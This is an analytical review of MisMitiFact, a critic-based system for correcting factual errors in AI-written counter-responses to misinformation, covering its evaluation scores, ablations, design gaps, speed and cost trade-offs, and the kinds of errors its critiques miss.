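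Most of that larger difference, 0.033 of the 0.054, comes from the number score, which may be unreliable. Xu and colleagues also test chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the generator to work step by step. With Vicuna on PUBHEALTH, this method gets the highest faithfulness score of all six systems, 0.892, and the lowest number score, 0.673. If a third of the numbers in its replies were wrong, they would hardly be the most faithful. More likely, GPT-4o-mini rates some replies low because they contain no numbers. The vaccine replies probably contain few numbers too, since the ones written by crowdworkers average only 0.07 numbers each.

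MisMitiFact beats Self-Refine on entities and faithfulness in all four settings, though sometimes only slightly. Self-Refine, however, has the higher FActScore in all four. This is odd, because faithfulness and FActScore both measure agreement with the evidence and the same model grades both.

The length penalty seems to explain Self-Refine's lead better than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that its use of language-model feedback may bias language-model judges in its favour. The same judge produces the faithfulness scores, where Self-Refine trails. In Xu and colleagues' example, Self-Refine's feedback lists the male majority among homeless people as missing from the reply, so the generator is likely to add it. MisMitiFact's number and entity critics only prompt replacements. If Self-Refine's replies are slightly longer, the penalty alone could produce its lead of 0.006 to 0.039. Counting the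 atomic facts in each system's replies would settle this.

MisMitiFact does better than Self-Refine on both numbers and refutation when Vicuna writes the drafts, but worse on both when LLaMA-2 does. Perhaps LLaMA-2 gives better feedback on its own drafts than Vicuna does, whereas MisMitiFact uses the same critics for both, but the differences are too small to be sure.

MisinfoCorrect with evidence refutes claims better than MisMitiFact in all four settings, by 0.010 to 0.073, although Xu and colleagues write that MisMitiFact matches or surpasses the best baselines in refutation. MisinfoCorrect also has a slightly higher overall score on PUBHEALTH with both generators. It is clearly worse overall only with LLaMA-2 on the vaccine claims, mostly because its FActScore drops to 0.490. In the other three settings, its replies scored about as well as MisMitiFact's, even though it uses no critiques.

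Giving MisinfoCorrect the evidence raised its overall score by 0.088 to 0.208. Even the smallest gain is larger than the biggest difference between MisMitiFact and Self-Refine. For anyone building such a system, putting good evidence in the generator's prompt is therefore a higher priority than working on critics.

### How accurate the critics are

Xu and colleagues also use G-Eval to rate how accurately each critic identifies inconsistencies between a draft and the evidence. These ratings stay on the original scale from 1 to 5:

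| Dataset, generator | Numbers | Entities | Topic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, Vicuna-1.5 | 4.77 | 4.44 | 3.86 | 4.21 |
| PUBHEALTH, LLaMA-2 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, Vicuna-1.5 | 4.98 | 4.33 | 2.93 | 3.36 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, LLaMA-2 | 4.96 | 4.38 | 4.08 | 4.18 |

If errors are rare, a critic that never finds one can get the same excellent rating as the number critic. Suppose 95 of 100 drafts contain only correct numbers, and the judge gives 5 to a right critique and 1 to a wrong one. A program that always prints "The numbers are correct" then averages 4.8. On the vaccine claims, where most drafts may contain no numbers, the program could average very close to 5.

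The high ratings are evidence against the worry that the number critic learned from its unbalanced training data to object to every number, since a competent judge should lower its rating for false alarms. The ratings don't measure what share of real errors each critic finds or how often its proposed replacement is right, which matter most to someone who wants to use the critic.

The topic critic is weaker, especially on vaccine claims with Vicuna, where it scores 2.93, slightly below the middle of the scale. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tweets' informal language and varied topics may be responsible, but that doesn't explain why the same critic scores 4.08 on the same claims when LLaMA-2 writes the drafts. Vicuna's drafts may go off topic in ways that are harder to recognise, or the critic may wrongly flag more of them.

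### What happens without some of the critics

Xu and colleagues ran two *ablations*, tests in which they removed part of the system and measured how the results changed. One removed the topic critic, and the other removed the number and entity critics together. The table gives the change in each score, so a negative figure means that the system did worse without the removed part.

| Dataset, generator | Removed | Numbers | Entities | Faithfulness | Refutation | FActScore | Overall |
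|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, Vicuna-1.5 | number and entity | −0.061 | +0.006 | −0.003 | −0.021 | +0.023 | −0.011 |
| | topic | −0.090 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.044 | +0.017 | −0.040 |
| PUBHEALTH, LLaMA-2 | number and entity | −0.033 | +0.001 | +0.017 | +0.031 | +0.003 | +0.003 |
| | topic | +0.033 | −0.029 | −0.038 | +0.003 | −0.079 | −0.022 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, Vicuna-1.5 | number and entity | +0.001 | 0.000 | −0.025 | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.004 |
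| | topic | −0.007 | −0.039 | −0.065 | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.024 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, LLaMA-2 | number and entity | +0.022 | −0.003 | −0.019 | +0.004 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| | topic | +0.039 | −0.014 | −0.042 | −0.025 | +0.021 | −0.004 |

The topic critic contributes more to the overall score than the number and entity critics in every setting. Removing it lowers the score by 0.023 on average, while removing the number and entity critics lowers it by less than 0.004. The entity score hardly changes without the entity critic, and the number score falls only on PUBHEALTH. The method is mainly meant to correct individual numbers and names, yet the topic critic helps most, despite having the lowest accuracy rating.

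One possible reason is that the drafts contain few wrong numbers or names, so those critics usually have nothing to correct. The judge may also respond more to large changes. A number critique typically replaces one value, whereas a topic critique can make the generator rewrite the whole reply around the claim. Rewriting gives the generator another chance to use the evidence, which could also explain why removing the topic critic lowers faithfulness by 0.038 to 0.065 and often has less effect on refutation, the quality it should affect most.

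With LLaMA-2, the number score rises on both datasets when the topic critic is absent. Perhaps fewer rewrites mean fewer opportunities to garble a correct figure, as the small refiners that Yang and colleagues tested did. Given the sample size, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

If the results hold, the topic critic alone would do nearly as well as all three critics together. But generated drafts may still contain occasional wrong numbers that matter a great deal to readers, and an average over 100 replies barely reflects rare errors. A better test of the number and entity critics would use only drafts known to contain wrong numbers or entities.

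### Gaps in the design

MisMitiFact does not compare its final reply with the plain draft that the same generator writes from the claim and the evidence using the first prompt. This comparison would show whether the whole procedure helps. The system already produces the draft, so grading it would have required only more calls to GPT-4o-mini. The nearest substitute is MisinfoCorrect with evidence, but it differs from MisMitiFact in other ways besides lacking critiques.

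Even a gain over the plain draft could come from the second attempt rather than from the critiques. Separating the two effects would require a test in which the generator is told to check its draft against the evidence and revise it, but receives no critique. Neither ablation includes this test, because each keeps at least one critic.

The paper reports no error bars. Anik and colleagues do report standard deviations, which allow a rough estimate. Their scores for factual accuracy have a standard deviation of about 0.19 across replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If MisMitiFact's scores vary as much, and two systems' scores on the same claim have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 percent interval for the difference between them is

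±1.96 · 0.19 / √100 ≈ ±0.037

The overall score averages five measures, so its interval should be somewhat narrower. Of the four overall differences between MisMitiFact and Self-Refine, only one (+0.054) clearly exceeds this margin. Most of the changes in the ablation are also within it, but removing the topic critic lowers faithfulness in all four settings, so that effect is probably real.

Xu and colleagues report scoring 100 claims per dataset, but their vaccine test set should contain only about 31. They use 80 percent of the claims for training, 10 percent for development and 10 percent for testing, and there are 307 vaccine claims. The development and test portions together contain about 61, so either some 39 of the scored claims were also used to train the critics, or the actual split differed from the description. If the vaccine scores are based on only 31 distinct claims, the interval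 above widens to ±0.067. PUBHEALTH doesn't have this problem, since a tenth of its claims is about 215.

No person rated any of the replies. Human raters would be particularly useful for judging refutation, because whether a reply leaves part of a claim unrefuted depends partly on how readers understand it.

### A human comparison of refined and unrefined replies

Anik and colleagues had people judge replies with and without a final revision. Their system uses Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open model about the same size as LLaMA-2. It finds evidence in a fixed collection and on the web, summarises it and writes a reply. In the last step, which they call the refinement agent, the model rewrites the reply to be clearer and more respectful while keeping the facts.

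Three annotators chose between the version with this last step and the version without it, and preferred the refined reply in 72 percent of cases. The automatic scores tell a more mixed story:

| | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Informativeness | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Refinement made the replies more polite and probably less informative, with no sign of better accuracy. The annotators may well have preferred the refined replies for their tone. This is a real benefit because readers of a counter-response care about tone, but it isn't evidence that revision corrects facts. The refinement agent also had no factual critiques to work from, so its results are weak evidence of what MisMitiFact's critics could achieve.

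The comparison was not blind either, because the instructions told annotators that Response A came from the system without the refinement agent and Response B from the system with it. People who know which version is supposed to be improved may favour it. A fair test would hide which system produced each response and randomise the order.

Anik and colleagues tested their system on the same collection of vaccine tweets that Xu and colleagues use. Llama-3.1-8B with a carefully written prompt and no outside evidence scored 0.94 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.96 for the full system. A model only one or two generations newer than LLaMA-2 therefore left almost no room for improvement on this measure, although the high scores may reflect a lenient judge.

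### How often current models contradict their documents

Vicuna-1.5 and LLaMA-2 date from 2023, so how useful critics are today depends on how many errors newer generators make when given the evidence. Studies from 2026 report very different figures, partly because they count different things.

The lowest rates come from *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which has models explore databases and report what they find. It counts statements that are factually correct but could not have been derived from the data. The average rate across three collections was 0.61 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.95 percent for GPT-5.2 and 4.08 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

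*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on questions about documents. With 32,000 tokens of input, the best model fabricated 1.19 percent of its answers, other leading models 5 to 7 percent, and the median model about 25 percent. With 128,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 3.19 percent, and only 5 of the 26 models tested at that length stayed below 10 percent.

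Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the questions. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes testing for made-up answers by asking about people or things that do not exist in the documents. DeepSeek-V3, given 128,000 tokens, answered 88.3 percent of ordinary questions in agreement with the documents but invented answers to 30.4 percent of the questions about nonexistent entities, so the skill of finding the right fact is evidently separate from that of admitting there is none.

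Some slightly older models fall between these extremes on a test of whether answers and summaries stick to their sources. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates of 6.26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.85 percent for GPT-4o and 16.44 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Tests also become easier as models improve. *HalluHard* (2026) notes that the GPT-5 family can reach around 1 percent on LongFact, an established test of long factual answers, even without searching the web. LongFact tests general knowledge rather than use of a supplied document, but the result shows why a low rate on an old benchmark is weak evidence about harder tasks.

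None of these studies reproduces MisMitiFact's task. Its evidence averages 1,100 to 1,500 tokens, which should make errors rarer than in the long-document tests. But a reply to a false claim has to discuss wrong figures alongside right ones, which may make confusion more likely. Nobody has published how often Vicuna or LLaMA-2 drafts contradict the evidence in this task either, so the improvement since 2023 is hard to quantify.

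A strong current generator probably leaves the critics much less to correct, so a larger share of their critiques would be false alarms. Suppose a number critic flags 80 percent of drafts with a wrong number and 5 percent of correct drafts. If 10 in 100 drafts contain a wrong number, it produces 8 useful critiques and 4 or 5 false alarms. If only 1 in 100 does, it produces about six false alarms for every useful critique. A critic that helped LLaMA-2 could therefore make a stronger generator's replies worse.

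Many small and mid-sized open models still make up answers at high rates. But the errors in those tests mostly come from answering when the document has no answer, and MisMitiFact's number and entity critics aren't trained to report that.

### A short evaluation protocol

A developer could run a better test with the existing data and a modest budget:

1. Have one generator write a draft for each claim, and compare five versions of it: the unchanged draft, a revision without critiques, a revision with MisMitiFact's critiques, a revision with self-feedback, and a revision with self-feedback that answers separate questions about numbers, entities and topic. Every version starts from the same draft, so the differences come from the revision. Run the test with a 2023 generator and with a current one.
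2. Use only claims that played no part in training. PUBHEALTH's 215 test claims would give an interval of about ±0.025 under the assumptions above. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would take roughly 1,400 claims.
3. List the false statements in each claim and count how many the reply refutes. A reply that refutes none should fail outright, however faithful it is. FACTS Grounding, a test of answers from documents that Google DeepMind (2024) published, has a similar rule and disqualifies answers that don't properly address the request before it scores their accuracy.
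4. Count the wrong statements that each revision fixes, the new ones it introduces and the correct ones it loses. Report these counts without a length penalty, along with the length of the reply.
5. Test the judge before using it. The swapping procedure that creates training examples can also put known errors into correct replies, and a judge that misses them is no use for comparing systems. Google DeepMind averages the verdicts of three models from different companies, which also reduces dependence on the quirks of one.
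6. Have at least two people rate 100 or more pairs of replies without knowing which system wrote them, in random order. They should judge accuracy and refutation separately from tone.
7. Report an interval for every difference and correct for the number of comparisons. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that models invent when writing code, gives an interval for each model's error rate and corrects its comparisons between models in this way. It also shows why the unit of counting needs care: GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate of five models per package mentioned and the lowest per response, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. For counter-responses, the equivalent is to report errors per statement and per reply, and to count refusals separately.

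## Measuring speed and cost

MisMitiFact's final texts are about as good as those from self-feedback, so the case for the critics depends on how much time and money they save. Xu and colleagues measured how many critiques each model produced per second on one machine running one copy of the model. The T5-large critics produced 0.925 per second, 5.6 times the rate of LLaMA-2, which is about nine times the size of each critic and produced 0.165.

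A critique took 1.08 seconds and a piece of self-feedback took 6.06 seconds. Critiques are also much shorter. In the homelessness example, the three critiques total 28 tokens and the self-feedback is 124 tokens long.

### From critiques to finished replies

The calculations that follow are illustrations, because Xu and colleagues don't report average lengths or the time for drafts and revisions.

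Each reply needs three critiques, and it is unclear from the paper whether the rate of 0.925 per second is for single critiques or sets of three. If it is for sets, the critics are 5.6 times as fast per reply. If it is for single critiques and the critics run one after another, critiquing a reply takes 3.24 seconds, and they are about 1.9 times as fast.

The example weakly suggests that the count is in sets. A single critique in the example averages 9 tokens, and if T5-large took 1.08 seconds to write 9 tokens, it would be less than half as fast as the much larger LLaMA-2. It is more plausible that it wrote the set's 28 tokens in that time. But reading the evidence also takes time, and a topic critique that reports an error can reach 30 tokens alone.

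The large model also still has to write the draft and the revision. If each takes 3 seconds, the times for a finished reply are as follows:

| | Draft | Criticism | Revision | Total | Gain over self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback | 3.0 s | 6.1 s | 3.0 s | 12.1 s | |
| Critics, if 0.925 counts sets of three | 3.0 s | 1.1 s | 3.0 s | 7.1 s | 1.7 |
| Critics, if 0.925 counts single critiques | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | 9.2 s | 1.3 |

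The critics take half of the total running time, so making them faster can at most double the overall speed. PURR avoids this limit because its small model makes the edit itself.

### Small models or short critiques

If 124 tokens is a typical length, LLaMA-2 wrote about 20 tokens per second, so 28 tokens of feedback would take about 1.4 seconds plus the time to read the prompt. If reading took half a second of the original 6.1, the total would be about 1.8 seconds. Three critics take 1.1 or 3.2 seconds, so LLaMA-2 with short feedback would be slightly slower than the critics in the first case and clearly faster in the second.

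Much of the gain may therefore come from shorter critiques rather than smaller models. If the 0.925 figure refers to sets of three, the 5.6-fold speedup is roughly the product of critiques that are 4.4 times shorter and critics that produce tokens only 1.3 times as fast. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the short critiques, but they didn't test a version of Self-Refine that asks for short feedback.

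Shorter feedback could be worse, since a model that writes less has less room to compare the draft with the evidence. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a study of fact-checking for peer reviews, gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. On reviews from natural language processing, its method cost about half as much as having GPT-5.5 judge each comment whole, and about a quarter as much when the model skipped its reasoning. On the two other sets of reviews, skipping the reasoning lost 1.7 to 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The loss might be larger for LLaMA-2, which would be cheap to test.

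### How fast newer checkers are

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, timed several small checkers on 2,700 responses, each with its source text. The table puts their figures beside MisMitiFact's:

| Checker | Parameters | Output | Graphics card | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MisMitiFact | 0.74 billion per critic | one critique or three | RTX 3090 | 1,080 ms |
| MiniCheck | 0.77 billion | score | GTX 1080 | 131 ms |
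| LettuceDetect, two sizes | 0.15 and 0.40 billion | unsupported words marked | A100 | 53 and 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe, four versions | 3 to 14 billion | score | A100 | 60 to 198 ms |

In a Grounding Probe, a language model processes the source and the response without generating any text. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the response contains unsupported content.

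MiniCheck is the closest match to MisMitiFact's critics, with almost the same size and design. It took about an eighth of MisMitiFact's time on a GPU from 2016, probably because it returns a score rather than writing text. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different texts. The 14-billion-parameter probe, nearly twenty times the size of a critic, was also faster than MisMitiFact, but it ran on a much better GPU.

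A fast checker is of little use if it is inaccurate. Rathmayr and colleagues measured how often a checker ranks a response with unsupported content as riskier than one without, where guessing would score 0.5. MiniCheck scored 0.663, the larger LettuceDetect 0.864 and the best probe 0.894. None of the three corrects errors, but using them to screen responses before the critics run would add at most about a fifth of a second.

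Small models on cheap hardware can also be slow. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe HallDetect, which runs on a single consumer card such as an RTX 3060. It works in two stages:

1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, quantised (compressed) to 4 bits per parameter, copies out up to ten claims from the response.
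2. A verifier with 435 million parameters compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. It needs less than 1 GB of memory.

Ten claims can therefore require 310 passes of the verifier. Oukelmoun and colleagues count passes, parameters and memory but report no running times, so HallDetect's speed is still unknown. They leave open whether a single call to a language model that reads the whole source would be quicker, but it might well be for short replies. Copying out the claims of a 75-token reply at LLaMA-2's speed would take almost 4 seconds before any checking began, although 4-bit compression would probably shorten that.

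A small local model can also be slower than a large remote one. *ClaimCheck* (2025), which finds evidence for a claim and judges the claim, took 79 seconds on average with Qwen3-4B on an RTX 4070 and 66 seconds on an H100, a data-centre card. The same pipeline took 32 seconds with o4-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

### What changes on a busy server

Xu and colleagues' test measures roughly how long a single reply takes. For a platform that answers thousands of claims, the number of replies each card can produce in an hour matters more, and that calculation gives a different result.

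The main reason is *batching*, which means processing many requests together. To write one token, a GPU has to load all of the model's parameters from memory, and the requests in a batch share that work. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) measured the effect on a small model that looks for malicious instructions in documents. A single request took 404 milliseconds, mostly spent writing an explanation of about 36 words. In batches of 32, the time per request was 37 milliseconds. Faster serving software reduced the time for a single request only to 293 milliseconds.

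Batching helps both LLaMA-2 and the critics, but the critics leave more memory free for larger batches. At 16 bits per parameter, LLaMA-2 fills about 13.5 of the 24 GB on an RTX 3090, while all three critics together fill 4.4 GB.

With batching, reading takes up a larger share of the processing time. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B on an H200, another data-centre card, reads about 66,200 tokens per second and writes about 5,170. The writing speed implies that the card was serving many requests at once. At those speeds, writing one token takes as long as reading about 13. A prompt with evidence is far more than 13 times as long as a short critique, so reading the prompt takes longer than writing the critique.

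A rough estimate for MisMitiFact follows from three assumptions: that this ratio also holds for LLaMA-2 and T5-large, that the cost of a token is proportional to the number of parameters, and that each prompt has 1,400 tokens, of which 1,200 are the claim, the evidence and fixed instructions. The table gives the cost of self-feedback relative to three critics that each read the whole prompt:

| Self-feedback by LLaMA-2 | Cost, with three critics = 1 |
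|---|---|
| 124 tokens | 6.0 |
| 28 tokens | 3.5 |
| 28 tokens, with the 1,200 shared tokens already processed | 1.1 |

The critics' small size matters more on a busy server than in the single-instance test. Shortening the feedback removes most of their advantage in the single-instance test but not on a busy server, because LLaMA-2 still has to process the evidence.

The last row shows how to avoid that. The generator has already processed the claim and evidence to write its draft, and a server can keep the result in memory and reuse it for the feedback. T5's encoder can't reuse evidence this way because its representation of each word depends on the entire input, including the draft. Newer models such as Qwen3-0.6B process text from left to right, so a critic built on one could process the evidence once and use the result to answer all three questions. The vaccine claims share one web page,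 which such a critic could process once for the whole collection.

On weak hardware, reading the input can take most of the time even for a single request. On a graphics processor, *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant that runs on the user's own device, needed 1 second to start its answer with 3 retrieved passages and about 3.5 seconds with 15. Writing the answer took 11 to 18 seconds. On an ordinary processor, the wait before the first word grew from about 13 seconds with no passages to 55 seconds with 15. A newsroom that ran MisMitiFact on a laptop without a graphics card would notice the delay from reading the same evidence three times.

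Running the critics in parallel reduces the wait but not the amount of computation. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran two checkers at the same time on two cards in one machine, they took 1.33 times as long as the slower checker alone. If each MisMitiFact critic takes 1.08 seconds and the same overhead applies to three, running them in parallel would take about 1.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds one after another.

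Skipping the revision when all critics approve saves more time. If they approve 80 percent of drafts, the average job takes 4.7 or 6.8 seconds instead of 7.1 or 9.2. Self-feedback can also stop early, which reduces its average from 12.1 to 9.7 seconds. The critics would then be 2.1 or 1.4 times as fast as self-feedback.

### Current prices and the break-even point

Someone who uses a commercial model as the generator pays per token and could have the same model give the feedback. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed these rates in September 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

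| Model | Input | Input already processed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price) | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

Customers who can wait for their results pay half the normal price. Anthropic charges 2.5 to 10 percent of its normal input price for text its servers have already processed, and combines this discount with one for batches.

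Critics have a one-off cost *F* for data, training and testing, and a running cost *c* per reply. If self-feedback costs *s* per reply, the critics pay for themselves after

N = F / (s − c)

replies. If *s* is no larger than *c*, they never do. For an API, *s* is the number of tokens read and written, each multiplied by its price. For a rented card, *c* is the hourly price times the seconds per reply, divided by 3,600.

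Take GPT-5.6 Sol as the generator, with the same 1,400-token prompt and 124 tokens of feedback. Then

s = (1,400 × 4 + 124 × 20) / 1,000,000 = $0.00808

For the critics, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives a price of $1.58 per hour for two A800 data-centre cards, or $0.79 for one. If the three critics take 3.24 seconds, the less favourable case, *c* is $0.00071. The 30 hours of training cost only about $24 at that rate, so most of *F* is people's time. With an assumed total of $3,000,

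N = 3,000 / (0.00808 − 0.00071) ≈ 407,000 replies

That is about 35 times the number of claims in PUBHEALTH. A large social media platform could reach that volume, but a fact-checking organisation probably wouldn't.

The result depends heavily on the model and on how economically it gives feedback. The next table shows the cost of feedback for 1,000 replies, which compares with $0.24 or $0.71 for the critics:

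| Feedback | Luna | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 tokens | $0.43 | $8.08 | $20.20 |
| 28 tokens | $0.31 | $6.16 | $15.40 |
| 28 tokens, with 1,200 input tokens already processed | $0.10 | $1.84 | $4.60 |

The break-even point for Sol rises to about 2.7 million replies when feedback is short and evidence is reused. OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text for reuse, but the revision also benefits from the stored text. Any hidden reasoning the model writes before its feedback counts as output and would raise costs again.

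Luna is so cheap that the critics might never pay for themselves. They would need batching, which could lower their cost to a few cents per 1,000 replies, and even then it would take several million replies to recover $3,000. A developer could also pay Luna to criticise drafts by Sol or Astra, which would give separate feedback without training anything.

These prices assume that the rented card is always busy. One A800 costs about $570 a month to rent, whether or not any claims arrive. The rent alone equals the price of Sol's 124-token feedback on about 70,000 replies a month, or 2,300 a day. Hosted checkers avoid this fixed cost. *PremiseCheck* lists one, Jev, that charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, or about 6 cents per 1,000 replies if each is checked once.

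Prices can also fall before a developer recovers the cost of training. Until 30 July 2026, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. At those prices, critics that cost $0.71 per 1,000 replies would have saved $1.43 compared with Luna's longer feedback. After the price cut, they cost $0.28 more than that feedback.

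## Errors the critiques miss or introduce

Xu and colleagues report average scores for MisMitiFact but don't count the errors that survive revision or that the critiques introduce. Other researchers have measured several such errors in similar systems. Others follow from MisMitiFact's design, but nobody has tested how often they occur.

### Choosing the wrong value

After detecting a wrong number, a critic still has to find the right one among the about 23 numbers in the evidence for a typical PUBHEALTH claim. Some of these are *distractors*, values that look like the right correction but describe something else. In the homelessness example, 66 percent is a distractor when the correct figure is the share of all homeless people who are male.

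Chen and colleagues give an example of an error by PURR, their direct editor, that they attribute to distractors. The draft stated that the first orca in captivity arrived in 1965, lived at the Seattle Aquarium and was named Wanda. One evidence passage described a crew from Marineland of the Pacific trying to capture Wanda in November 1961. Another confirmed the year and described her as coming from the waters off California. PURR changed the year to 1961 and the aquarium to Marineland of the Pacific. Chen and colleagues don't specify which change was wrong, but it is presumably the aquarium, because the passages connect Marineland with the crew and don't mention where the orca lived.

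The automatic scores don't detect this error. Attribution rose from 0.33 to 0.77 and preservation was 0.77, so the edit meets Chen and colleagues' definition of a "good" one. Checking that the replacement occurs in the evidence doesn't detect the error either, because every distractor also occurs there.

In another example, the draft credited James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence mentioned operations in 1500 and 1610, neither by Sims. PURR kept the surgeon but changed the year to 1610 and the country to the UK, which made the sentence even less plausible. MisMitiFact's number critic could not have repaired the draft either, because it can only propose replacing a single number, and the draft needed more than that.

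The generator may not reject a bad replacement, because large models are unreliable with numbers too. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in pairs of claims and evidence and asked models whether the claims were true. Accuracy fell by up to 62 percent, even for leading commercial systems. Longer prompts generally lowered accuracy further, but most models recovered substantially when the prompt included worked examples with altered numbers. A developer could try a similar approach with MisMitiFact by showing the generator a few wrong critiques that it should ignore.

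Training can also help small models. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy after fine-tuning models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on claims with altered numbers. The fine-tuned models beat a 32-billion-parameter model without this training. Random replacements were redundant in the training data, which is another reason to choose MisMitiFact's swaps more carefully. But these models only judge whether a claim is true, which is easier than naming the right number.

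A program can also test each correction before using it. It can put the proposed number into the draft sentence and use a separate fact-checker to test whether the evidence supports the result. The checker then evaluates one complete statement, such as "57 percent of homeless people are male", instead of searching for a value.

### Corrections without a location

The critique "66 is not correct, the correct number is 57" doesn't show which 66 is wrong if the draft contains two. A program that replaced both would introduce an error, and one that also matched digits inside longer numbers would turn the year 1966 into 1957.

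Because of the template, a critique can be ambiguous when the same number appears twice in a text and only one occurrence is wrong. How often this happens is unknown. The swapping procedure can create such cases in training. For example, if an explanation contains both 57 and 66 percent and the procedure replaces 57 with 66, the critique marks 66 as wrong without identifying which occurrence.

One solution is to mark errors inside the text. FAVA, a system trained by Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, copies out the draft and puts tags around each wrong phrase, with the type of error and, where possible, a replacement. The tags show exactly where each error is, but the model has to write out the whole draft, which loses much of the speed of short critiques.

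Models also make mistakes with tags. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) built a similar system for financial text. They first tested six general models by having them insert tagged errors into ten passages. Each model made between one and seven mistakes that a program couldn't repair, such as changing words outside the tags. A program can at least detect changes outside the tags by undoing the marked changes and comparing the result with the original.

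For MisMitiFact, quoting a few words around the value would probably be enough, as in "66 in '66 percent of homeless people' is not correct". The position of each swap is known, so the swapping procedure could fill in this longer template automatically.

### False figures that the reply quotes

A critic can also "correct" a false figure that the reply quotes only to deny it, such as the 122,000 in the homelessness example.

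Philosophers distinguish between *using* words to assert something and *mentioning* words to discuss them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can distinguish the two. Its misinformation data come from the same collection of vaccine tweets and replies that Xu and colleagues use. GPT-4 misclassified 23.4 percent of the rebuttals as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified only 8.1 percent, but it also classified half of the real misinformation as harmless mentions.

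GPT-4 wrongly classified 10.2 percent of the rebuttals as misinformation, while a small classifier trained to detect fake news did so for 97.9 percent. A small model can therefore fail badly at this task, but MisMitiFact's critics should have a much lower error rate than that classifier, although nobody has measured it. They receive the claim along with the draft, and they train on journalists' refutations, some of which presumably quote the false number but are labeled "The numbers are correct".

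Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors with prompts that explain the distinction. A fine-tuned T5 critic would instead need training examples, which are easy to make by adding a sentence such as "The claim that 122,000 people are sleeping rough is false" to an intact explanation and keeping the label that marks its numbers as correct.

A program can also detect when a critique may have mistaken a quoted number for an error, by checking whether the supposedly wrong value occurs in the claim. It shouldn't discard every such critique, because a draft can adopt the claim's false figure as its own, as in "Of the 122,000 people sleeping rough, most are male". It is safer to pass the critique to the generator with a warning that the number may be quoted.

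### Several errors in one draft

The number and entity critics were trained on texts that each contained one wrong value, so each critic will probably correct only one when a draft contains several. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers, 396 responses (22.1 percent, apparently of those with any error) have more than one marked error.

Mishra and colleagues prepared FAVA for drafts with several errors by having ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors one after another into the same text. The training passages from Wikipedia contain 3.1 errors on average.

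MisMitiFact's explanations are too short to contain several errors, because few contain even two numbers. To create longer texts, a language model could paraphrase a few sentences from the evidence, and the swapping procedure could then change two or three values in the result. Without the paraphrase, a critic could find the errors by looking for sentences that don't match the evidence word for word.

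Separate critics can also produce corrections that conflict. Suppose the evidence gave two figures for people sleeping rough, 7,636 in Australia and 1,200 in Melbourne, and a draft contained the sentence "7,636 people sleep rough in Melbourne". The number critic could propose 1,200, and the entity critic could propose Australia. Either correction alone makes the sentence true, but applying both produces the false sentence "1,200 people sleep rough in Australia". The critics work independently and the system joins their critiques, so only the generator can prevent this.

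Applying one correction at a time and then running the critics again would solve both problems, but each round takes time and gives the generator another chance to damage correct text. Splitting the draft into single statements first is an alternative, but it can introduce new mistakes. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) describes the evidence on splitting as mixed and finds no method that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the original.

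### Errors other than numbers, names and topic

Mishra and colleagues also studied which errors language models make. They collected 600 answers to 200 questions from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models, and trained students marked each error as one of six types. The table gives each type's share of the errors in percent, with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi. (The figures 18.9 and 3.4 are what remains after subtracting the other shares from 100.)

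| Type | Example | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | a wrong date of birth | 42.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG, when PSG acquired him | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Contradictory sentence | he was never captain of Argentina | 18.9 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Invented | he has a famous "airplane kick" | 14.2 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| Subjective | he is the best player in the world | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
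| Unverifiable | he likes to sing for his family | 9.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

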